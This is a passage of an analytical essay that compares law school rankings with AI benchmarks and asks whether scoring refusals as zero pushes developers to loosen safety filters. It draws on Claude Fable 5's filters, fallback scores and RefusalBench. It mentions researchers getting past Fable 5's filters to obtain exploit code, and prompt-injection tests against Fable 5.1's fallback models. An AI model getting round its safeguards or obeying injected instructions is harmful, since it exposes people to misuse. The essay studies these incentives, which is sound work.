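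Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith's 2013 paper *Salience in Quality Disclosure* came closest to isolating the effect of the rank itself. U.S. News listed some colleges by rank and others alphabetically, but published the underlying data for both. Moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications when U.S. News printed the ranks, but had no effect when it listed the colleges alphabetically, even though readers could have worked out the ranks from the data. Publishing a refusal count in a separate table may therefore do little to help a model if the headline ranking still scores its refusals as zero.

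Small effects on applicants also fit with the view that rankings are mostly useful. Legal education is expensive, and few applicants can judge its quality. Sauder and Lancaster quote a dean, one of the few who supported the ranking, as saying that deans could once "pontificate" about their programmes and that numbers made this harder. Russell Korobkin argued in 1998 that the ranking's accuracy hardly mattered, because its real value was to bring the best students and the best employers together at the same schools. Sag (2024) argues in *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools* that applicants need rankings to compare more than 190 schools, but criticises U.S. News for relying on subjective surveys when it could use citation data.

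Rankings had modest effects on applicants, but schools still rearranged their scholarships, admissions and career services. This is partly because moving a few places in the rankings can matter a lot to a dean even if it matters little to any one applicant.

### The 2022 withdrawals and Columbia's data

Law schools complained about the U.S. News ranking for years while competing in it. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter warning applicants against it. In November 2022, Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop giving U.S. News their data, and dozens of other law schools followed.

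Yale's law dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the U.S. News formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, giving aid according to need and admitting working-class students. One complaint was that U.S. News didn't give full credit for jobs that schools paid for, including fellowships for graduates who go into public-interest work. The rule was a reasonable defence against schools that hired their own graduates to improve their figures, but it also lowered the scores of schools that funded genuine fellowships. Scoring refusals as zero has the same drawback, because it stops models from skipping hard tasks but also penalises refusals made for good reasons.

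U.S. News used public data to keep ranking the schools that had withdrawn, but it changed the formula. In the ranking it published in May 2023, job placement and bar exam results made up 58% of the score. The weight of the reputation surveys fell from 40% to 25%, and selectivity now made up only 10%. U.S. News also gave full credit for many school-funded fellowships. The new formula made the ranking more volatile, and some schools rose or fell many places without having changed much.

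Ranked organisations can therefore get the measure changed instead of changing themselves to suit it. It probably helped that Yale led the protest, because it had always been ranked first and nobody could easily attribute its objections to a bad result. A leading AI developer might have similar influence over evaluators, but a developer in tenth place that asked them to exclude its refusals would look as if it were making excuses.

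Columbia University is an example of how far organisations can go in response to rankings when they supply their own data. In 2022 it shared second place in the U.S. News ranking of national universities. Michael Thaddeus, a Columbia mathematics professor, published an analysis showing that several of the figures behind that position didn't match other records. Columbia later admitted to errors, including reporting that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students when the correct figure was 57%. It fell to 18th place. One case is little evidence of how common misreporting is, but it shows that even a very rich and famous university had figures this wrong in its favour.

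### Where the comparison with AI developers holds

Law schools resemble AI developers most in that both can quickly change a number that only partly reflects what they are supposed to achieve. An admissions office can raise its median within a year, and a developer may be able to lower a filter's refusal rate much faster than that. Making students better lawyers or a model more skilled is slower and less certain. By Espeland's criteria, public benchmarks with commercial rewards encourage this kind of shortcut.

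Removing a safety refusal is closer to admitting students by LSAT score than to gaming a ranking. A school that rejects promising applicants with low scores changes who becomes a lawyer, and a developer that loosens a filter changes what anyone can get from the model. Gaming, such as a school hiring its own graduates for a few months, changes little besides an employment statistic. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to give evaluators a version that refuses less than the public one. That could mislead customers about the product they will get, but it would leave the public safeguard in place.

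Because U.S. News used a median, a school could admit many low scorers without penalty as long as enough of the class was above the target. But when a benchmark scores refusals as zero, a model loses a point every time it refuses a task it could have solved. In this respect, a developer has more reason to remove refusals than a law school had to turn away applicants with low scores.

The self-fulfilling prophecy applies less well to AI benchmarks. A law school's rank affects the next year's survey answers and applications, and U.S. News counts both. Evaluators test each new AI model afresh, without counting the old model's score. A high score might still help the developer build a better model indirectly, by bringing in customers and money for computing. Earlier rankings could influence users' votes more, but Chatbot Arena keeps the models anonymous during voting, which should prevent most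 of this.

Developers also have more reason to keep refusals than law schools had to admit applicants with low scores. A school that rejects a promising applicant is unlikely to hear about it again, but a developer whose model helps someone break into a hospital's computers may face lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, even if the benchmark doesn't measure the harm to the victims.

### One ranking and many benchmarks

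The biggest difference between law school rankings and AI benchmarks is the number of measures. One magazine dominated the ranking of law schools and gave each school a single position, while AI developers can choose from hundreds of benchmarks and decide which results to announce.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Each of 146 benchmarks (63.2%) was used by only one developer, and 89 appeared with just one model. AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, was mentioned most often, in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed. The tenth most frequently mentioned benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

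Developers were also inconsistent about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others called it a test of reasoning or of work as an agent, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress, and less to allow comparison.

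A year later, developers were still reporting many different benchmarks, even within one subject. *SLR-Eval* (2026) covers releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. The 39 releases that reported a public coding benchmark used 26 different ones in total.

With this much choice, a developer whose model loses points for refusals can leave the benchmark out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. Developers usually leave out such tests because the best models already do so well that the scores no longer separate them. But they may also leave out a result because of cost or strategy, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. Business schools have a similar choice,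 because several publications rank them and they can pick which result to show on their websites.

Sauder and Espeland (2006) argued in *Strength in Numbers?*, roughly, that having several rankings is an advantage because when they disagree, no single one settles how good a school is, and a school that does badly in one can point to another. If that holds for AI, any one benchmark should put less pressure on developers than U.S. News puts on law schools. The drawback is that buyers find it harder to compare models, and a developer can point to a favorable benchmark to hide poor skill as easily as to avoid an unfair penalty.

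The benchmarks most developers share also contain few tasks likely to trigger a refusal. None of the fifteen most popular in 2025 mainly tested biology or computer security, and most covered mathematics, coding or general knowledge. But even a small share of sensitive questions can matter when models' scores are close. Biology makes up 10% of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that ranked second in popularity. A model that would have answered 90% of those biology questions correctly would lose 9 percentage points if a filter blocked them all.

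These counts are only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers often report safety and security results, so their data understate how often developers publish scores on sensitive tasks. Developers also can't stop other people from testing their models. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index and ranks developers whether or not they like its choice of benchmarks, much as U.S. News kept ranking Yale. If buyers come to rely on one or two such indexes, AI developers' position will be closer to that of law schools, at least on the tasks those indexes include.

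Criticism alone may not reduce a benchmark's influence. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in announcements came after the criticism. Law school deans had likewise kept competing in a ranking that nearly all of them had warned applicants about.

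### Who pays attention to the scores

Law school applicants had little besides rankings to go on, but people choosing AI models can try them first and ask colleagues who have used them. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they use leaderboards. Seven said they chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew, and one said this was how they chose 90% of the models they used. Seven also relied heavily on trying models themselves. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study.

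The paradox in the title is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them to narrow down the options. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that five of them had barely heard of leaderboards, and the researchers themselves counted only six who showed this "pragmatic skepticism". The sample is also very small. Five of the eight were doctoral students, and the researchers recruited them through one Canadian university and personal contacts. We therefore can't learn much from the study about a company that spends millions on AI.

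The answers also differed by field, though this comparison rests on even fewer people. All three researchers who worked on language processing said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with the top-ranked models. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. If that pattern is general, leaderboards have the most influence on the field that many developers of language models hire from.

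The experience of law schools suggests that AI developers might respond to a benchmark even if their customers ignore it and a good score gains them little. Deans responded to what they believed other people would do with the rankings, and one told the interviewers that, valid or not, "I don't think you can just ignore them". Administrators were convinced that employers followed the rankings, and career services staff worked under that assumption. Stake and Alexeev later looked for a response from employers in salaries and hiring and didn't find one. A developer could likewise loosen a filter to impress buyers who don't use the benchmark and instead choose models by asking a colleague.

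## How the scoring of refusals changes a model's rank

An AI model's rank can change without any change to the model if an evaluator scores its refusals differently. In June 2026, several evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under different rules for scoring refusals. On one science test, it ranked second under one rule and 94th under another.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released the model on June 9 as two products with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safety filters. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations, mainly ones that defend important software. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training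 a rival model on Claude's answers. Another filter covered work on building frontier AI models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The filter deliberately covers work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic also chose to block most biology and chemistry requests for now.

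When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Through the API, a blocked request fails unless the customer has turned on the fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switches models automatically and records the switch in a separate log. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators who used Claude Code had to search those logs to find out which model had done the work.

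Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the filters stricter than ideal so that it could release the model quickly, and said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is a poor guide to how often they trigger on benchmarks, which contain far more questions about chemistry and hacking than ordinary use does.

### Vals AI's two sets of scores

Vals AI, a company that tests models on work such as law, finance and coding, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One had Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

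The rule mattered most on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback (2nd place) and 55.56% without it (94th). The test has 198 questions, so the higher score is about 184 right answers and the lower one is 110. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the roughly 74 additional right answers. If it answered about 93% of the blocked questions correctly, the filters blocked about 80 questions, or 40% of the test.

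Only a tenth of the test is biology, so most of the blocked questions must have been about something else, very probably chemistry. Fable 5 was still able to answer chemistry questions, though. Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own tests.

The overall Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. If GPQA Diamond had made up even a tenth of the index, its fall alone would have lowered the index by nearly four points, so it must have had almost no weight. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected: GPQA, MMLU Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), MMMU (questions with images) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer). The refusals didn't threaten Fable 5's first place on the index, since it was about five points ahead of Opus 4.8, the previous week's leader.

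These results suggest that Anthropic's incentive to remove refusals differs greatly between benchmarks. Removing every refusal could gain it about a fifth of a point on the Vals Index, but almost 38 points on GPQA Diamond when refusals score zero, far more than it could hope to gain by improving the model. The fallback to the older Opus 4.8 recovered nearly all of those points, and 92 places, without loosening the filters. It worked so well because Opus 4.8 is also very good at GPQA. On a test where the older model is much weaker, a fallback recovers less, and some of the incentive to remove refusals remains.

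### What other evaluators did

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, in cooperation with Anthropic, and published only a score that included answers from a fallback model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. If every task counted equally, scoring those tasks as zero would have lowered Fable 5's score by less than about 8 points, because Opus 4.8 also gets questions wrong. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 may therefore have depended on the fallback.

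Fable 5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam looks less dependent on how refusals are scored. The model scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8, with 9% of tasks going to Opus 4.8 as the fallback. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those tasks as on the rest of the exam, it contributed roughly four of the 53 points. Without those points, Fable 5 would still have come first, at about 49%.

A laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, created Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. The test's evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often because the filters mistook other science questions for biology or cybersecurity. They separated the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part.

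| Tasks counted | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Those Fable 5 completed alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| All tasks, with the fallback | 22.0% | 24.0% |

On the first group of tasks, Opus 4.8 on its own scored 15.8%. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both groups, so the tasks that got past Fable 5's filters were probably not unusually easy. In this case, a score that counts only answered tasks seems a fair estimate of skill.

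The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The pass rate on tasks that involved Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. If 35% of tasks passed at that rate and 65% at 22.8%, the total would be 21.0%, one point below the published one. The evaluators may have counted refusals and model switches differently, or the figures may come from different runs. If 35% of tasks had been scored as zero, Fable 5 would have got about 15%, no better than Opus 4.8, even though it is clearly the stronger model.

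According to a note on the exam's leaderboard, the evaluators retried each blocked run until it finished. The score might be too low, according to the same note, because Anthropic might be supplying a weaker version without disclosing it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to test Fable 5 for a reason unrelated to refusals. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

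Anthropic had to choose between the same rules when it reported its own results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3%, GPT-5.5 83.4% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5's score includes the fallback, which took over partway through 20.9% of the attempts. If Anthropic had scored those attempts as zero, Fable 5 would have scored at most 79.1%, even if it had succeeded at all the others, which would have ranked it below both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

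The fallback also seems to have lowered Fable 5's score by more than the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 would suggest. Sending a random 20.9% of Mythos 5's attempts to Opus 4.8 would have lowered the score by only about one point, but Fable 5 scored 3.7 points less than Mythos 5. Some of that may be noise. Tasks at which Opus 4.8 is especially weak may also have triggered the filters more often, or switching models in the middle of a task may itself hurt performance.

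### ProgramBench and the blank exam paper

ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program, one already translated into machine code, and its documentation. The model has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Attackers also study compiled programs to find weaknesses. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocked all 200 tasks, even though the benchmark forbids decompilers, the tools that turn machine code back into something readable.

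Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 in June and explained that the filter blocks this kind of work. On the 166 tasks Anthropic considered reliable, Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how long it was allowed to work, and Opus 4.8 passed between 79% and 88%.

*交白卷也排第一？* ("First Place Even with a Blank Exam Paper?"), a 2026 Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that ProgramBench's leaderboard still ranked Fable 5 first because of its results on other benchmarks. Some people objected that a model that answers nothing should get zero. The article doesn't explain how the leaderboard's maintainers used the other results, and it gives no score alongside the rank, so it is weak evidence that they followed a considered scoring rule.

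Estimating a missing score from other tests can be a reasonable way to judge a model's skill. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, so a high rank for Fable 5 would have been a reasonable guess about the underlying model. But that rank would have been useless to a customer, who could not get Fable 5 to do any of the tasks. A score of zero would have been uninformative too. According to the same article, all the leading models completed 0% of the tasks when ProgramBench first appeared, so readers couldn't have told Fable 5's refusals from the failures of models that had tried.

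### A stricter filter in July

Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, after the US government issued an export control directive. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide by July 3. It had a new cybersecurity filter that blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Mercor, a company that makes tests of professional work, had scored the June version and ran the same benchmarks again. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering test, fell roughly 10 points to 54.8%. The blocked requests went to Opus 4.8.

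| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss came from observability tasks, in which the model must diagnose problems in a running system from its logs and other records. The score on APEX-Agents, which tests professional services work, barely changed. If Anthropic had made the model itself worse, we would expect some loss there too. The pattern fits a filter that blocks one kind of work, although Mercor did not publish the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 took over.

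Fable 5 lost 10 points on APEX-SWE but still came first, because Opus 4.8 scored only 45.3%. A model with a five-point lead would have lost first place after the same drop, through a change in its filter alone.

Some users thought in July that Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, credits the testing group BridgeBench with rerunning its tests and showing that the weights had not changed, but that the filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. When a blended score falls, then, readers can't tell whether the model got worse or the filter got stricter unless the evaluator also publishes the fallback rate.

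Some security tests did not set off the filters. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks relevant to security and saw no refusals. An evaluator therefore can't predict the refusal rate from a benchmark's subject and has to measure it.

### Fable 5.1 in September

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which again share the same weights. This time it published scores for both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster.

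| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% |

In a launch-page footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap between the first two models to tasks that triggered its cybersecurity filters. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The filters cut the model's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5 without changing the order.

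Paddo objects that none of the 66 tasks is about cybersecurity, so false alarms caused the lost points. The list of subjects supports this, and Anthropic called the filters in that test "less precise" than those it introduced later. But Anthropic did not say which tasks the filters had blocked, and work on graphics chips or compiled code can resemble parts of an attack.

Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives scores under both rules. This time it also gives the number of affected tasks for two of the benchmarks, which is enough to calculate their answered-only scores.

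| Benchmark | With fallback | Fallback tasks count as failures | Tasks without fallback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | about 42% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | about 86% |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | |

SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large computer systems running. A fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and another 32 with the fallback model's help. The same run scores 11% if every task involving the fallback model counts as a failure, 23% if the tasks solved with its help count as successes, and 42% if all the tasks it took part in are excluded. The 42% figure covers only a quarter of the tasks, so it is not a safe estimate of skill either.

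The affected tasks resemble the observability tasks in Mercor's test. Someone diagnosing a broken server has to look through its logs, settings and network connections, and an intruder does much the same. That may be why the filters affected these tasks so much in both tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models uses more than one rule for scoring tasks in which a safeguard stepped in. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating an ordinary desktop computer, these tasks got a zero. On most other tests, a fallback model completed them. Fable 5.1 still did best on OSWorld 2.0, with 77.9% partial credit compared with 75.4% for Opus 5, but its score there is not directly comparable with its scores on most other tests in the document.

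The September results also show that an evaluator has to decide how much of a task to fail when a filter blocks part of it. Anthropic ran ProgramBench with teams of agents working on each program, with the filters on and Opus 5 as the fallback. The fallback completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs but under 1% of all turns. If Anthropic had failed every run that contained a blocked turn, the score could not have been higher than 28%, even though Fable 5.1 completed more than 99% of the turns. Zero-scoring is much harsher on long tasks, because each extra turn is another chance for a false alarm to fail the whole run.

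### When a zero counts as a success

Anthropic's June announcement includes a chart of hacking tests on which Fable 5 makes no progress. The company presents this as a good result because it shows the filters stopping attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs.

A capability leaderboard that scored refusals as zero would make them look the same as complete failures, while a safety chart would present the same zero as a success. Both readings can be correct, because the chart shows what the safeguards prevent and the leaderboard shows what the product can do. But the score that reassures the safety team makes it harder to sell the model as the best at security work. A developer that removed the filters would improve the model's leaderboard score and worsen its safety result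 by the same amount.

The zeros on Anthropic's chart don't show what an attacker would get either, because the apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this in its system card and concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, and so adds no risk beyond that model. The protection this fallback gives varies greatly between tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
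|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: writing a full working attack on the browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Switching to Opus 4.8 removes most of the danger on the Firefox test but lowers the CyberGym score by less than six points. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so an ordinary user may get less help than these figures suggest, but the zero on the chart still covers only part of the product. The deployed score is more informative for judging risk, as it is for choosing a product.

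Fallbacks can also lower a safety score. Paddo describes tests in which attackers tried to take control of Fable 5.1 by hiding instructions in the material it was given. In the harder of two coding tests, fallback models handled 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against one of them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 answered directly. Anthropic likewise found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

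### How people vote on refusals

On leaderboards based on votes, users decide how much a refusal counts against a model. A Chatbot Arena user who gets one answer and one refusal, for example, chooses which is better. Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in 2025 and found that refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. They also did worse than responses in which the model said it lacked the ability to help.

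The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal, and when the model explained its refusal in detail. Voters therefore seem to give some weight to whether a refusal is reasonable, which zero-scoring never does. But they made the requests themselves, and they have little reason to consider anyone the answer might harm.

A few refusals can change a model's rank when ratings are close. Suppose two models each win half of their comparisons against the other. If one starts refusing 5% of prompts and loses every time it does, its share of wins falls to 47.5%. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, its rating drops by about 17 points, the same as the gap Singh and colleagues found between two identical copies of one model. Refusing 2% of prompts would lower it by about 7 points.

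Chatbot Arena has also offered a version of its ranking that excludes refusals. Readers can compare a model's positions in the two rankings to see how much of the difference comes from refusing.

Some rankings replace human voters with language models. Pasch found in a second study that models acting as judges rated ethical refusals more favorably than people did. But a judge has little to grade when an answer is blank. In July 2026 the software company MemClaw had five models write 100 questions, answer them all and grade one another's answers without knowing which model had written them. MemClaw's *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026) reports that Fable 5 left four answers blank because of its safeguards and finished third, with the lowest score of the five on factual questions. If blanks earned nothing, those four would lower the overall average by only 4%, but they would lower the average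 in a single category far more if most of them fell there.

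## What developers have done about refusals, and why

Scoring rules changed Claude Fable 5's rank, but a lower rank weakens a safeguard only if the developer responds by cutting refusals. In 2025 and 2026, developers publicly documented at least seven relevant changes. None clearly shows a developer cutting refusals because of its score on a capability benchmark, and two increased refusals.

| Change | Date | What the developer changed | Effect |
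|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | the model | fewer refusals on political topics |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | the model | partial answers in place of some refusals |
| Hermes 4 (Nous Research) | August 2025 | the model | far fewer refusals than most rivals |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | the cybersecurity filter | more refusals |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | August 2026 | the biology filter | fewer refusals |
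| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | the cybersecurity filter and the policy behind it | fewer refusals |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | the training data | less hacking skill |

### What would count as evidence

A case is stronger evidence that a benchmark led a developer to reduce refusals if the change came after the score, the developer named the score as a reason, and we can set other causes aside. For example, a filter might drop a model from first place to fifth on a hacking benchmark. If the developer loosened the filter a month later and said it did so to regain first place, although no customer had complained, that would be about as strong as public evidence gets.

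When a developer cuts refusals after a bad benchmark score, the timing is weak evidence that the score was the reason, because evaluators publish scores every week and almost any change follows a bad one somewhere. Which refusals the developer cut can help show why it cut them. A developer trying to raise its scores would start with the kinds of request that benchmarks contain, while one trying to please customers would start with the kinds that customers make.

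### Hermes 4 and its refusal benchmark

Nous Research, which publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, went furthest in treating refusals as a fault. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal benchmark called RefusalBench, unrelated to the abstention test of the same name. The team wrote 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each response was a refusal.

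A model gains points on RefusalBench by answering, except in three categories where it gains points by refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
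| GPT-4o | 17.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.79 |

If the prompts are spread evenly over the categories, a refusal earns credit on about 16 of the 166, and a model that refused everything would score about 9. GPT-5 scores barely above that. The smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, scores below it, so either the spread is uneven or some safe replies didn't count as refusals. For instance, if a reply gave a suicidal user a helpline number, the judge might have treated it as an answer.

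RefusalBench is a more extreme case than a capability benchmark that scores refusals as zero. On a hacking test, a model earns a point for a working attack, so refusing loses a point only if the model could have solved the task. RefusalBench measures how often the model refuses, so in 29 of the 32 categories the developer can raise the score only by making the model refuse less. Teknium and colleagues list the result under "Alignment", next to tests of how well the model follows instructions.

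It is less clear whether the developers also trained Hermes 4 on RefusalBench. Much of their training data came from rejection sampling, in which a model answers the same task many times, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains on those that pass. They call each pairing of tasks and checker an environment. The report puts the label "[env]" on five environments that it describes as sources of training data, and also on RefusalBench. Other tests run in the same software, such as LiveCodeBench, don't have the label.

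But RefusalBench appears only in the chapter on evaluation, where Teknium and colleagues say they used it "as part of our evaluation process". They also point out that a training environment and an evaluation program are the same thing, and they published all their environments as open-source code. The label may therefore mean only that the code is in that collection. They don't say in the main text whether they trained on the prompts. If they did, the benchmark was used directly to remove refusals, and the score of 57.1 is inflated because the model was tested on prompts it had been trained on.

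Even then, the score would probably not be the original motive. Teknium and colleagues call their models "neutrally-aligned" and criticise rivals for "policy rigidity", meaning that they put policy first even when a prompt is plainly fictional. They seem to have wanted a model that rarely refuses and then written a test to show they had one. Capability benchmarks probably didn't push them towards this, since most of the other 17 tests they report cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reading and writing, where models have little to refuse.

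Nous Research may not have removed any refusals. Developers usually teach a model to refuse late in training, and the smallest Hermes 4 started from a base version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which hadn't had that later training. It scored 74.3 with reasoning, compared with 42.2 for Alibaba's finished Qwen3 of the same size. The two larger models started from Llama 3.1, but Teknium and colleagues don't specify which version. A developer who starts from a base model can get a low refusal rate by not training it to refuse.

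### Llama 4 and GPT-5

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it also reported that the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta presented this as part of an effort to reduce political bias, and compared Llama 4's political lean with that of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

The number Meta cited was a measure of refusals and bias that the company had chosen itself. Criticism from politicians and users that chatbots leaned left explains Meta's cuts to refusals at least as well as any ranking does. Refusing to discuss abortion or immigration also doesn't protect third parties the way refusing to help build a weapon does, so cutting those refusals is weak evidence of whether Meta would loosen safeguards on biology or hacking to raise a benchmark score.

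OpenAI used to train its models either to answer in full or to refuse when a request could be harmless or dangerous. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it introduced "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as the safety policy allows. The training penalises answers that break the policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards other answers for being helpful. If someone asks how much energy will ignite a particular firework mixture, the model can explain general safety principles and leave out the figures.

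OpenAI said it adopted safe completions because judging a request by the user's apparent intent works badly for questions with both good and bad uses, which are common in biology and computer security. This reason concerns users and risk rather than benchmark scores. Safe completions wouldn't raise scores much on most capability benchmarks anyway, because answers that offer only general principles earn no credit on a right-or-wrong test.

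They didn't help on RefusalBench either, where GPT-5 scored 11.34, lower than the older GPT-4o's 17.67. GPT-5 may have refused more of those prompts, or the judge may have counted partial answers as refusals. In the second case, the developer got a worse score for replacing refusals with more useful answers.

### A stricter filter under government pressure

In 2026 Anthropic made one of its filters stricter, clearly in response to a report by Amazon researchers and the US export controls that followed it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a way around the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The export controls barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models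 for everyone on June 12.

Anthropic considered this a minor failure and thought the Amazon technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. When it tested older and weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

Anthropic still trained a stricter filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that the filter would also cause more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with the new filter, which lowered its score on Mercor's software engineering test by ten points.

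The government's order easily meets the three conditions that a score would have to meet to count as the cause. The change followed the order, Anthropic named the order as the reason, and it is hard to think of another explanation, because the company thought the behaviour it was blocking was mostly harmless. Anthropic also had more at stake. A developer may lose some customers over a poor benchmark result, but the export controls had kept Anthropic from selling the model to anyone for almost three weeks.

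### Fewer false alarms in August and September

Anthropic then loosened two filters. It announced the first change on August 7 in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon.

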